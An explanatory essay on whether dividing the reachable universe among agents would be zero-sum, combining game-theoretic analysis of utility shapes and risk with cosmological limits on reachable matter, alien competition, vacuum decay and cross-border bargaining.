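# Dividing the Universe Among Agents: Territory, Unbounded Wants and Whether the Far Future Is Zero-Sum

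## When dividing a fixed stock is zero-sum and when it is not

Some models of the far future assume that technology has stopped improving and that every piece of matter within reach has an owner. The owners, usually called agents, could be civilisations, governments, artificial minds or alliances among them. An agent is anything that prefers some outcomes to others and acts on its preferences. Because the stock of matter is finite, whatever one agent holds is unavailable to the rest, and people who use these models disagree about how much room that leaves for cooperation. Much of the disagreement concerns game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other parties decide.

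*Is the far future inevitably zero sum*, a post on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, describes a gloomy view from a tweet by someone it names only as Richard. Richard expects far more interactions in the distant future to be zero-sum, with one side's gain the other side's loss, or worse. He thinks agents will by then have extracted all the value that the physical world can yield, and will have only its division left to compete over.

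The post's author, who goes by Srdjan, turned the claim into a small model with three conditions. First, N agents divide the physical universe among themselves. Second, each has used the resources in its territory as well as it can to satisfy its own goals. For example, one fills its region with computers that simulate endless pleasant experiences, and another fills its region with paperclips the size of a few atoms. Third, science is finished, so no agent can find a better way of turning matter and energy into what it wants. Srdjan then argues both sides of whether trade would still benefit the agents in such a world, and whether they would eventually make every worthwhile trade. A more basic question is whether dividing a fixed stock is zero-sum if the agents can do nothing except hold larger or smaller shares.

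A commenter on the post listed several premises that the argument needs but that might be false. It may be impossible to partition the universe finitely. The agents may not compete at a common size or on a common timescale; the commenter gave that premise even odds. There may be an upper bound on what agents want, or there may be only one agent. The commenter thought that unlimited wants and multiple agents are fashionable assumptions, but that neither is guaranteed. A related complaint elsewhere in the discussion is that nobody has a good theory of when something counts as a single agent with many semi-independent parts and when it counts as many agents.

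Whether agents conflict over a fixed stock depends on how much they want. Suppose agent A can use at most 30% of the stock and agent B at most 50%. If A holds 90% and B holds 10%, A can give B 40 percentage points and both will have all they can use. A sensible division therefore ends any conflict between them. Conflict requires agents that keep wanting more over the whole range available, and the rest of this section assumes that they do.

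### Sums of utility, not of resources

People loosely call theft or an election "zero-sum" because it moves property or power around without creating any. In *“Zero Sum” Is a Misnomer*, Abram Demski objects that the payoffs in game theory are utilities, not resources, and that a transfer that leaves total resources unchanged is often far from neutral in utility.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent likes better. The expected utility of a gamble is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. If A rates having nothing at 0, half the stock at 0.7 and all of it at 1, then A would rather have half for certain than flip a coin for all or nothing, since the flip has an expected utility of only 0.5.

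These numbers have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to all of A's utilities, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any of A's choices, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather. Demski illustrates this with matching pennies, a game in which Alice and Bob each call heads or tails, and Alice wins if the calls match while Bob wins if they differ. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the two payoffs always add up to 1. If Alice's wins score 100 instead, the total is 100 when she wins and 1 when Bob wins, but neither player has a reason to play differently.

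So a sum of utilities means nothing until someone has chosen the scales. To allow for this, we call an interaction zero-sum, or constant-sum, if some choice of scales makes the agents' utilities add up to the same number in every outcome, including gambles. The two terms are equivalent because subtracting a constant turns any constant sum into zero. With two players, we can plot each outcome as a point, with Alice's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other. The game is zero-sum if all the points lie on one straight line that slopes downwards.

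Demski prefers the term "completely adversarial" for games in which no outcome is a Pareto improvement on any other. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off, and an outcome that allows no such improvement is Pareto-efficient. Pareto efficiency doesn't require adding anything up across agents, so it avoids the trouble with scales. But it is a weak property, because a division that gives one agent everything and the other nothing can be Pareto-efficient.

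The terms positive-sum and negative-sum describe changes better than they describe games. A change is positive-sum if it can leave every party better off, and negative-sum if it leaves the parties with less between them than they had before, as when a thief breaks some of the goods while stealing the rest. Which term applies depends on the baseline. One of Demski's commenters gives the example of two people who arm-wrestle for a candy bar. The match is zero-sum if they would otherwise have had to split the bar somehow, positive-sum if they would otherwise have had no bar, and negative-sum if each would otherwise have had one. A positive-sum change need not actually leave everyone better off. A comment on *What Are Non-Zero-Sum Games? A Primer* reads "positive-sum" as a gain that the winners could in principle share so that everyone benefits, whether or not they do.

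### Two agents with shares x and 1 − x

Two agents, A and B, divide a fixed stock of size 1. A holds x and B holds 1 − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. Each cares only about its own share. If both have linear utility, so that equal increases in an agent's share are always worth the same to it, A's utility is x and B's is 1 − x. These add up to 1 however the stock is divided.

Dividing a fixed stock is not zero-sum when both agents have diminishing utility, so that each further unit is worth less than the one before. For example, let A's utility be √x and B's be √(1 − x), where x is A's share of the stock. When A has everything, the sum of their utilities is 1. At x = 0.9 it is 0.95 + 0.32, or about 1.26, and at an equal split it reaches its maximum of 0.71 + 0.71, or about 1.41. Rescaling the utilities cannot make the sum constant. If we multiply A's utilities by a and B's by b, the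 weighted sum is a when A has everything and b when B does, so a constant sum would require a and b to be equal. But then the sum at the equal split is still 1.41 times the sum at either end.

Square-root agents have no common interest in equality. Going from x = 0.9 to x = 0.5 raises their total utility, but neither agent is trying to raise the total, and A has no reason to agree because A's utility falls from 0.95 to 0.71. Any change in x that helps one agent hurts the other, so every division is Pareto-efficient, just as it is for linear agents.

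In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Eric Drexler observes that under logarithmic utility, one party's losses may exceed the other's gains, yet their interests remain directly opposed. Logarithmic utility means that every doubling of resources is worth the same amount. If the division moves from 50:50 to 90:10, then on a natural-logarithm scale the winner gains 0.59 and the loser loses 1.61. Drexler still calls the division of fixed resources a zero-sum game. This is right in the loose sense that one party gains only if the other loses, but not in the technical sense, which requires the gains and losses in utility to cancel out. Conservation of energy may fix the total that the agents hold, but it does not fix the total value of those holdings to them.

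### What changes when the agents can gamble

The difference between linear and square-root utilities matters only when outcomes are uncertain, as they are whenever two agents might fight and neither can be sure of winning. If the agents chose only among divisions whose outcome was certain, only the order of each agent's preferences would matter. Squaring the square-root utilities preserves that order and makes them sum to 1 again.

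Suppose two agents can either split a fixed stock or flip a fair coin for all of it. If each agent's utility is linear in its share, the flip and an equal split are both worth 0.5, so neither agent gains by splitting equally instead of flipping. If utility is the square root of the share, the flip is still worth 0.5, but an equal split is worth about 0.71, so both prefer the split. Each would also prefer any guaranteed share above a quarter to the flip, because √0.25 = 0.5. Every division between 25:75 and 75:25 is therefore better than the flip for both agents, though they still disagree about which of those divisions to choose.

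The size of the stake also matters. Suppose that each square-root agent already holds half the stock and the coin decides only which of them gains 0.5% of the stock from the other. The risk is then about as bad for each agent as a certain loss of one part in 40,000 of its holding. When the flip is for everything, the risk is as bad as a certain loss of half. A commenter on Demski's post points out that someone with £100 sees a noticeable difference between a sure £50 and an even chance of £100, while someone with £10,000 hardly does. Disputes over small pieces of territory can thus be nearly constant-sum even among agents with diminishing utility, and the shape of the utility function matters when the disputed shares are very large.

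How special is the linear case? Assume that neither agent has increasing returns, which means that no further unit is ever worth more to it than the one before. Then the division is constant-sum over gambles only if both utilities are linear. The proof takes a few lines. Write u(x) for A's utility and v(1 − x) for B's. If the sum is constant on some choice of scales, there are positive numbers a and b and a constant c such that

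a·u(x) + b·v(1 − x) = c for every x from 0 to 1,

and therefore

a·u(x) = c − b·v(1 − x).

Without increasing returns, the graphs of u and v never bend upwards; each is either straight or flattens as it rises. On the right-hand side of the equation, replacing x with 1 − x reflects the graph of v from left to right, which does not change the way it bends, but the minus sign turns it upside down, so the right-hand side never bends downwards. The left-hand side never bends upwards and equals the right-hand side for every x, so its graph must be a straight line. This means u is linear, and the equation then makes v linear too. Conversely, if both utilities are linear, one can choose scales on which each agent rates getting nothing at 0 and getting the whole stock at 1. The two utilities then sum to 1 for every division, and the expected utilities sum to 1 for every gamble over divisions.

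If only one agent has linear utility, dividing a fixed stock need not be zero-sum. Suppose A's utility equals its share of the stock and B's equals the square root of its share. A coin flip for the whole stock gives each an expected utility of 0.5. A certain 60:40 split gives A 0.6 and B about 0.63, so both prefer it.

The condition on increasing returns cannot be dropped either. Suppose A's utility from a share x is x², so that A values each further unit more than the last, and B's utility from a share y is 2y − y². Since B's share is 1 − x, B's utility is 1 − x², and the two utilities add up to 1 for every division although neither is linear. A would rather flip a coin for the whole stock (0.5) than take half (0.25), while B would rather take half (0.75) than flip (0.5). They have opposite attitudes to risk, so each would reject any gamble that the other prefers to a certain division.

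The definition covers any two agents whose preferences are completely opposed, gambles included, because their utilities can always be scaled to add up to a constant. Suppose each agent's utility runs from 0 for nothing to 1 for the whole stock. For any division, there is a probability p at which A is indifferent between that division and a gamble that gives A everything with probability p and nothing otherwise, so A's utility from the division is p. Since the agents are completely opposed, B must be indifferent as well. B gets everything in the gamble with probability 1 − p, so B's utility from the division is 1 − p, and the two utilities add up to 1.

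This argument lets the agents choose among all gambles over the outcomes. In an ordinary game the players randomise separately, so only some gambles can arise. Robert Aumann asserted in a 1987 survey that opposed preferences over this smaller set are enough to make a game zero-sum, but he gave no proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou gave two proofs in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009). One scales the first player's gains and the second player's losses from 0 to 1 and considers the outcome where the two numbers differ most. The players can mix the strategies that lead to the best and worst outcomes so that the first player values the mixture as much as that outcome. Since the players are opposed, the second must also value them equally. The average difference over the mixture must then equal the largest difference anywhere. But the mixture gives some weight to the best outcome,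 where the difference is zero, so this is possible only if the two numbers never differ.

Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024), in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum*, extended the theorem to a much wider class of games, including some with infinitely many options. They trace the idea to a 1957 book by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. In a footnote, they warn that a game whose players are opposed over its plain outcomes need not remain adversarial once the players can randomise. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) contains the same warning and adds that the zero-sum property does survive randomisation. The square-root agents, for example, are opposed over every division but agree about the coin flip. Anyone who argues that the far future must be zero-sum because only distribution is left has shown only that agents are opposed over plain outcomes, and needs a further premise about risk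 to conclude that the future is zero-sum.

### Opposed interests and the cost of fighting

The coin flip destroyed none of the stock, but a real fight would presumably use some of it up, whatever the shape of the agents' utility functions. Suppose a fight destroys 20% of the stock and gives each side an even chance of taking the rest. The table shows each agent's expected utility.

| What the agents do | Linear utility | Square-root utility |
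|---|---|---|
| Split the stock equally | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Flip a coin for everything, at no cost | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fight for everything and lose 20% of it | 0.40 | 0.45 |

Linear agents don't mind the coin flip, but even they do better to split the stock than to fight over it. People often conflate three separate claims here: that agents' interests are opposed, that their expected utilities have a constant sum, and that fighting is wasteful. Agents have opposed interests over shares whenever each always wants more, which is true in both columns. Among agents without increasing returns, expected utilities have a constant sum only if the agents are linear and nothing they can do destroys resources. Whether fighting is wasteful depends on weapons and defences, and the waste gives linear agents a reason to settle that their attitude to risk does not. Drexler likewise considers the costs of conflict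 in addition to diminishing returns, since an actor that tries to grab a very large share risks provoking opposition and losing more than the extra share was worth.

The label "zero-sum" tends to obscure the waste. In a truly zero-sum game, harming one player always benefits the other, and one of Demski's commenters notes that this is a narrow class of situations. In the division model, A gains nothing by burning B's territory unless A ends up with more territory. Demski thinks the most common mistake people make with the label is to infer that they should use minimax, choosing the option with the least bad worst case, as though the other side wanted only to do harm. Square-root agents who reasoned this way about each other could easily convince themselves to start a fight that both would give something up to avoid.

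With more than two agents, even a constant sum leaves room for cooperation. If three linear agents have shares that add up to 1, their utilities also add up to 1, but A and B can both gain by combining against C. Demski notes that any two-player game, however friendly, can be embedded in a three-player zero-sum game. So in the N-agent model, no particular pair of agents has to be enemies, even under the assumptions most favorable to the pessimist. The result about linearity still applies to any two agents when all other shares are fixed, because they then divide a fixed amount between them, as in the case of x and 1 − x.

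Richard's claim therefore needs more than finished technology. The stock must be fixed, and it must split into separate territories whose contents matter only to their owners. Each agent's wants must keep growing with its resources, and in strict proportion to them if gambles are to be constant-sum too. Each agent's claim to its territory must be secure, so that nobody wastes resources racing for unowned matter or fighting over what others hold, and the shares must not change over time. The agents must have no trades left to make, and no agreements they could have made before they knew what each would hold. Whether the stock is fixed is partly a matter of cosmology, because the expansion of space limits how much matter anyone starting from here could ever reach.

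## How much can be reached, and whether it splits into separate territories

Nothing travels faster than light, and distant galaxies are moving away from us because the space in between is expanding. In ΛCDM, the model most cosmologists accept, the expansion is speeding up because of dark energy, an unknown form of energy that fills all of space and doesn't thin out as space grows. In the long run, distances between far-apart galaxies will double about every 12 billion years. A ray of light that leaves Earth today will pass many galaxies, but the gaps between them will take longer and longer to cross. Neither that light nor any spacecraft that leaves today or later will ever reach galaxies that are now beyond a certain distance.

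*Space races* (Sandberg 2018), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, puts this horizon at about 5 billion parsecs, or 16 billion light years, with some 10^22 stars inside it. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021), a paper from the same institute, gives 16.5 billion light years, about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. The figures agree, as expected, since both works assume ΛCDM. One calculation in Sandberg's report uses 4.71 billion parsecs, which would make the volume about a fifth smaller, but that hardly matters when the number of stars is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Fewer than 5% of the galaxies now visible are still within reach.

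The size of the stock also depends on how fast the agents travel and when they leave. At a steady 10% of light speed they would get a tenth as far and reach a thousandth as much matter. Each year of delay puts about three more galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the volume. By Ord's figures, waiting 10 million years loses about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies, a billion years about 20% and 10 billion years about 80%. Two agents that had not yet set out could negotiate for a billion years and lose no more than the 20% destroyed by the fight in the previous section's table, provided nobody else took the galaxies in the meantime.

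A fixed amount of matter also doesn't determine how much anyone can do with it. About 98% of matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas so thin that collecting it may be hopeless. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7% of it into light. Timing could matter even more. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information is proportional to the temperature, and space is cooling. Ord calculates that an agent that waited 500 billion years could get a trillion times as much computation from the same energy, if temperature were the only obstacle. He treats this as an upper bound, because perhaps no hardware could work in such cold, and he notes that other researchers have disputed how useful the waiting would be. But if the estimate is even roughly right, agents that rush to use their matter before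 a rival can take it may lose far more than they are fighting over.

### What would make the stock unbounded

Even if the universe is infinite, only a finite part of it can be reached, because the rest lies beyond the horizon. Nautilus' *Could the Universe Be Finite* argues that the part we can see is a tiny part of an endless universe, and many cosmologists suspect that space has no edge.

A different kind of dark energy could remove the horizon. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density. In ΛCDM, w is exactly −1. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion keeps accelerating and the reachable stock stays finite. Above −1/3, expansion slows down, and a ray of light can pass any number of galaxies if it travels long enough. Below −1, expansion eventually tears apart clusters, stars and atoms, so the agents' time ends before they have used all the space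 available to them.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a survey of millions of galaxies, has found signs that dark energy changes over time. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) puts their strength at 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which other data are combined with DESI's. Gialamas, Hütsi and colleagues (2025), in *Quintessence and phantoms in light of DESI 2025*, found compelling evidence that dark energy is decaying. In one model, they also found a 93.8% preference for a future transition that may end with the universe collapsing. A collapse would bring the clusters back towards one another and eventually end every claim to territory.

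That percentage holds only within the model, though, and dark energy can vary without ever removing the horizon. Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported in June that the acceleration continues. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, wrote in November that eternal expansion is still the conventional expectation and that a collapse is a remote possibility. Assuming a finite stock remains the sensible default, but that assumption depends on a forecast about dark energy, which nobody understands.

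Other new physics could have a similar effect. Faster-than-light travel would remove the horizon. Ord also points out that if anyone could extract energy from dark energy, the supply would grow without limit as space expanded.

Even an unbounded stock might leave each agent with a bounded share. If there is any chance of civilisations arising on other planets, an agent expanding through an infinite universe will eventually meet others on every side. Together they would divide the universe into infinitely many finite parcels. An infinite set can be divided so that infinitely many parties each get an infinite share, but Ord doubts that this is practical in a universe with no natural centre from which to measure the shares, where the parties can communicate no faster than light. Matter may also decay before anyone arrives to use it. So neighbours would still be dividing a fixed amount, as A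 and B were when they split a stock of size 1.

The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a scheme for getting infinite computation from finite energy by working ever more slowly in structures that grow without limit. ΛCDM rules out such structures because anything that drifts beyond a certain distance can never come back, but a universe with w above −1/3 might allow them. If any share, however small, could yield unlimited computation, two agents that wanted only computation might have little reason to quarrel over who gets the larger share.

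### Where physics draws the borders

Gravity holds clusters of galaxies together while the space between clusters stretches. Eventually the gaps become too wide for light to cross, isolating each cluster. Sandberg's report gives about 10^11 years for this to happen. Ord calculates 150 billion years and cites other estimates of 100 and 175 billion. After that, anyone living here will be able to reach only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that include the Milky Way and Andromeda. If every group were that size, today's 20 billion reachable galaxies would split into about 360 million isolated groups.

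Contact with the farthest settlements would end much sooner. A ship that travels more than 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the horizon, can never return or get a message home. Only about 2 billion galaxies are close enough for settlers to report back.

These borders run around clusters and need not match the borders between agents. Two rivals in the same cluster may stay in contact for as long as they last, while an agent that holds a thousand clusters will become a thousand branches that cannot consult one another. Ord thinks the branches' values might drift so far that we would be tempted to say new civilisations had replaced the old one, so the partition may increase the number of agents as well as separate them. The borders are also not entirely fixed. *Risks from bad space governance* mentions the idea of pulling galaxies together into "hyperclusters" before expansion separates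 them, which would take a lot of coordination.

Long before regions lose contact with each other, delay makes rules hard to enforce. If someone conquers a galaxy, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, and then they have to decide who should respond. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that no system of distant punishment could work on that scale. For comparison, a footnote says that historical empires held together with message delays of up to about three months.

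In *Outrunning the law*, Armstrong, Sandberg and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2015) consider what happens when powerful groups try to constrain weaker ones in deep space. They expect the competing groups either to flee at a large fraction of the speed of light or to expand en masse and claim as much as they can. Both would be fairly easy for any spacefaring group of reasonable size.

Fugitives travelling near light speed are very hard to catch. If a fugitive leaves at 99% of light speed and the police follow 100 years later at 99.9%, they catch up after about 11,000 years, some 11,000 light years away, ignoring the expansion of space. If both can travel at the same top speed, the police never catch up. A fugitive that settles beyond the pursuers' horizon can never be caught. Armstrong and colleagues add that a group could prevent escape by expanding first, so that fugitives would find its law already in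 place wherever they went.

Forethought's proposal relies on the same advantage. Every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the "nightwatchman" of the title, with enough power over the new colony to stop it from seizing others' territory or endangering everyone else. Enforcement would then be local and immediate. But somebody would have to choose the rules before the first probe leaves, and a flaw common to all the nightwatchmen would affect every colony at once. Forethought would probably oppose the plan if nobody could guarantee that the AIs would enforce only a narrow code.

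### Other claimants

All 20 billion galaxies would be available to us only if nobody else wants them. Even a civilisation outside our horizon could be a rival, because one up to 33 billion light years away, twice the distance to the horizon, could set out today and reach some of the same galaxies as us. The horizon is the only limit if civilisations are too sparse ever to meet, but if they are common, they will run into their neighbours before they reach it.

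S. Jay Olson developed much of the theory of civilisations that expand between galaxies. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) explains that he inferred how fast they expand from our not seeing any that appear large in our sky, and how often they arise by treating our own date as a typical birthdate for one. His model also needs a detailed function for how births vary over cosmic time, so how much is left unclaimed at any date depends on that function as well as on speed. According to Sandberg's report, Olson's civilisations convert the matter they control into waste heat, which would leave later arrivals with little worth taking.

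Hanson and colleagues replaced the function with a simple power law. They assume that life has to pass several very unlikely "hard steps" before it produces a civilisation like ours. With n such steps, the chance of having passed them all by a given time rises as the nth power of that time. Most advanced life should then appear much later than we did, on planets around stars that last far longer than the Sun. To explain why we are early, they suppose that "grabby" civilisations expand fast, visibly change whatever they occupy and prevent newcomers from arising there. New civilisations can therefore arise only before grabby ones have filled the available space.

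The model implies that grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, that each will end up with between about 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. A share of that size would give our descendants between 0.0005% and 0.15% of the galaxies that Ord counts as reachable. Delay would also do much more harm, because negotiators could lose most of the territory under discussion during a billion years of talks. The model assumes that borders are secure, with each civilisation simply stopping when it runs into another.

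These numbers depend heavily on a single data point, humanity's date, and on treating it as a random draw from the birthdates of grabby civilisations. They also have to be consistent with the fact that nobody has noticed any aliens. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimated that about six hours of the Sun's energy would be enough to begin settling the entire reachable universe, and that civilisations in millions of galaxies could have reached us by now. This suggests that there are very few such civilisations. Hanson and colleagues reply that if grabby civilisations expand at close to the speed of light, they have already reached most of the places from which they could be seen coming, so observers like us should expect to see none.

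The claimants may also be hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) proposes that automated industry might spread without the enormous energy use that astronomers look for. An empty-looking sky would then be weaker evidence that the territory is free. Ord describes how a civilisation could hide on purpose by delaying all visible activity in each galaxy until light from that activity could no longer outrun the expanding frontier. An agent that didn't mind waiting might lose little by doing this.

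### What a border settles

Suppose the universe has been divided, and each agent cares only about what happens in its own region and can neither help nor harm anyone outside it. However fiercely the agents competed over the shares, their future after the division is neither zero-sum nor cooperative, because nothing one agent does affects what another cares about.

The standard example of a harm that could cross a border is vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state. If it isn't, some event could tip a small region into a lower one, and the change would spread at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything in its path. Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025), in *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, surveyed 105 physicists and received 20 answers. On average, the respondents gave a 45.6% chance that decay is physically possible.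 Asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could trigger decay if it is possible, 11 of the 20 answered 0%, often because natural events have already been more violent than anything a civilisation could produce. Five answered 90% or more, because they expect that a sufficiently determined civilisation could do anything physics allows. An average means little when opinion is this divided, and the reported average of 18.8% is also hard to square with the individual answers, since those five, together with one answer of 50% and one of 10%, would already bring the average of all twenty above 25%.

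If one agent could set off vacuum decay, the others would have a strong common interest in stopping it, even if they were selfish. The danger grows with the number of independent agents. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, a post on a discussion forum, argues that such a disaster would become almost inevitable with hundreds of thousands of agents. If each of 300,000 agents had a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever triggering one, the chance that at least one agent did so would be 95%. That calculation assumes the risks are independent, but they all depend on whether physics allows vacuum decay and how easy it is to trigger.

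The expansion of space protects distant settlements from a bubble that grows at the speed of light. A commenter on the post objects that probes flying apart at nearly twice the speed of light would put some of civilisation beyond the reach of any disaster, but if space didn't expand, the bubble would eventually catch every slower ship. Because space does expand, a bubble that starts here today can never reach anything now more than 16.5 billion light years away, and one that starts after the clusters have separated can destroy only its own cluster. Until the clusters separate, the agents have reason to watch one another and perhaps to contribute to shared protection.

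However, isolation does not help an agent that objects to what others do in their own territory. Forethought gives the example of a civilisation that creates suffering on an astronomical scale behind defences that nobody can breach. Its victims suffer just as much after their region has drifted out of sight.

To see how such preferences affect the division, suppose agents A and B each get a region with 100 units of matter. A fills its region with simulated minds that have pleasant lives. B likes to re-enact historical wars with simulated soldiers who really suffer, but would accept bloodless re-enactments, with actors who feel no pain. Per unit of matter, A values pleasant minds at 1 and real re-enactments at −0.5, wherever they are, and doesn't mind bloodless ones. B values real re-enactments at 1 and bloodless ones at 0.9, and cares about nothing else.

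If each does as it likes, B gets 100 and A gets 100 − 50 = 50. Both could do better without moving any matter across the border. A could offer to run bloodless re-enactments on 20 of its own units if B switches entirely to the bloodless kind.

| What happens | A's utility | B's utility |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 50 | 100 |
| Both keep the deal | 80 | 108 |
| Only B breaks it | 30 | 118 |
| Only A breaks it | 100 | 90 |
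| No deal, and something destroys B's region | 100 | 0 |

Both agents would be better off if A gave B between about 11 and 50 units to switch. Both have linear utility, so the division was constant-sum when each cared only about the size of its own share. Here they also care about how the other uses its share, which makes a bargain possible if A's dislike of B's current use is strong enough. If that dislike were only 0.1 a unit, A would gain 10 from B's switching, less than the 11 that B would need in return, so no bargain would benefit both.

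The bargain also depends on B being willing to accept something else. Suppose that B cares only about real re-enactments and that all 200 units of matter go either to those or to pleasant minds. If w units go to re-enactments, B's utility is w and A's is (200 − w) − 0.5w, or 200 − 1.5w. Multiply B's utility by 1.5 and the two always add up to 200, so the agents are in a zero-sum game even though each has its own territory. A's dislike of re-enactments also gives it more to gain from attacking B. Taking over B's region and filling it with pleasant minds would gain A 150, compared with 100 for an agent that cared only about its own share. Even burning the region would gain A 50, as the last row of the table shows, while the selfish agent would gain nothing.

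Distance makes the deal hard to keep. Each agent gets more by breaking it, whatever the other does, and if both break it they are back at 50 and 100. Forethought describes a similar agreement between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. From far away, a computer running what Andy promised looks much like one running something else, and Earl might go on keeping his side of the deal for 2 million years before learning that Andy had cheated. An agent whose partner lived in a different cluster would never learn of any cheating that began after the two clusters had lost contact. Before they separated, A and B would therefore need to build something into each region that would hold its owner to the deal.

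How much A would offer also depends on how much utility it would lose. In the example, A loses 20 units of utility by giving up 20 units of matter, because every unit is worth the same to it. If A's utility had almost levelled off by the time it had 80 units, it would lose very little by giving up the other 20.

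## How an agent's utility grows with its resources

A ceiling on an agent's utility doesn't necessarily make the agent easy to satisfy, though people often confuse the two properties, and an agent with no ceiling may care very little about the second half of the universe. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, a forum post about attitudes to risk, defines an agent's utility from some amount of resources as the utility of the best outcome it could bring about with them. The shape of the utility curve therefore depends on technology as well as tastes. The post also gives one general reason to expect diminishing marginal utility, which is that an agent carries out its best projects first, so each later project is worth less to it. But an agent that can repeat its best project indefinitely, such as running one more happy mind, never has to move on to worse ones.

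Let x again be an agent's share of a stock of size 1. Logarithmic utility grows more slowly as x increases but, like linear utility, has no ceiling. A bounded function such as x/(x + k) approaches a ceiling of 1 without reaching it, and equals 1/2 when x = k. A satiated agent gains nothing from resources beyond some finite share.

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount of resources that an agent values exactly as much as the gamble. To find it, look for the share whose utility equals the gamble's expected utility. The square-root agents of the first section, for example, valued a coin flip for the whole stock as much as a certain quarter of it. Certainty equivalents don't change when someone rescales the utilities, so they allow a fair comparison between agents. The table gives them for an even chance of ending up with 1% or 100% of the stock. (With 0% in place of 1%, the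 logarithmic agent would prefer any sure share, however small, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.)

| Utility from a share x | Kind of utility | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| x² | Increasing returns | 71% |
| x | Linear | 50.5% |
| x/(x + 100) | Bounded | 50.3% |
| √x | Diminishing, no ceiling | 30% |
| log x | Diminishing, no ceiling | 10% |
| x/(x + 0.01) | Bounded | 2.9% |
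| x up to 2%, then constant | Satiated | 1.5% |

The two bounded functions behave very differently. An agent with utility x/(x + 100) would need a hundred times the reachable universe to get halfway to its ceiling, so the ceiling matters only for amounts that nobody will ever hold. Half of the reachable universe gives it 50.2% as much utility as the whole, so in any dispute over territory it would behave almost exactly like a linear agent.

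An unbounded utility function can be nearly flat over the same range. Going from one star to 10^22 stars takes about 73 doublings, and going from half of them to all of them takes only the last one. An agent with logarithmic utility and half the stars would therefore accept at most about a 1 in 73 risk of dropping to one star for a chance at the rest. A bounded agent that gets half its maximum utility from one star would accept a risk of at most about 1 in 5 × 10^21.

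Every agent in the table except the satiated one has non-saturating utility, meaning it always prefers more resources. The assumption that agents never have enough therefore covers even an agent that prefers a guaranteed 3% of the universe to a 50% chance of all of it.

### Who competes with whom

*No Easy Eutopia*, a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and freely within our solar system. If two agents each want a society like that and little else, they need only two of about 10^22 planetary systems, so they hardly compete over quantity. They could still fight if both insisted on having the Earth.

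A linear agent and an easily satisfied one can both get nearly everything they want. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a case where most people want a common-sense utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians, who want to maximize the total wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. The majority could take the Milky Way and leave all the other accessible galaxies to the utilitarians. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the utilitarians would lose one part in 20 billion of what they could have had.

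An easily satisfied agent that begins with almost the whole stock may trade most of it away for a small benefit. Suppose E has utility x/(x + 0.001) and owns 99% of the stock, while L is linear and owns 1%. There is a 1% chance that E's territory turns out to be worthless, perhaps because aliens have already used it up. L offers E insurance. If the territory is worthless, E gets L's 1%, and if the territory is good, E keeps 10% of the stock and L takes the other 90%. E's expected utility rises slightly, from 0.9890 to 0.9893, because 10% of the stock satisfies E almost as well as 99%, and the insurance protects it from having nothing. L's expected share rises from 1% to 89%.

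When two agents' utilities both grow linearly with resources, any division between them is constant-sum. If one has 90% of what it could have, the other has 10%. Forethought doubts that trade would help such agents much unless some single use of matter is valuable to both.

In practice, agents may not know how each other's utility grows with resources. An easily satisfied agent could pretend that its utility is linear in resources and demand half the universe when a galaxy would be enough, and an agent whose utility really is linear has no easy way to prove that it isn't bluffing.

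### How growth changes the reasons to fight

Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* concerns a stock that is about to grow. Suppose A and B each hold half of a stock of size 1, and new technology will enlarge it to g. A can accept half of the enlarged stock or fight for 90% of it. If A fights and loses, it keeps only its old holding of 0.5. With a probability p of winning, A does better by fighting if

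p·u(0.9g) + (1 − p)·u(0.5) > u(0.5g).

The chance of winning that A needs is therefore

p = [u(0.5g) − u(0.5)] / [u(0.9g) − u(0.5)].

The next table gives this threshold for two amounts of growth. The bounded agent in the last row is halfway to its ceiling with its old holding.

| A's utility | Stock grows 1.5-fold | Stock grows 1000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing returns (x²) | 20% | 31% |
| Linear | 29% | 56% |
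| Logarithmic | 41% | 92% |
| Bounded (x/(x + 0.5)) | 44% | 99.9% |

When two sides are equally likely to win and the stock grows by half, every kind of agent in the table would rather fight, since even the bounded one needs only a 44% chance of winning. At the same odds, logarithmic agents start to prefer the equal split once the stock grows 1.8-fold, and linear agents once it grows fivefold. Agents with utility x² prefer to fight however much it grows.

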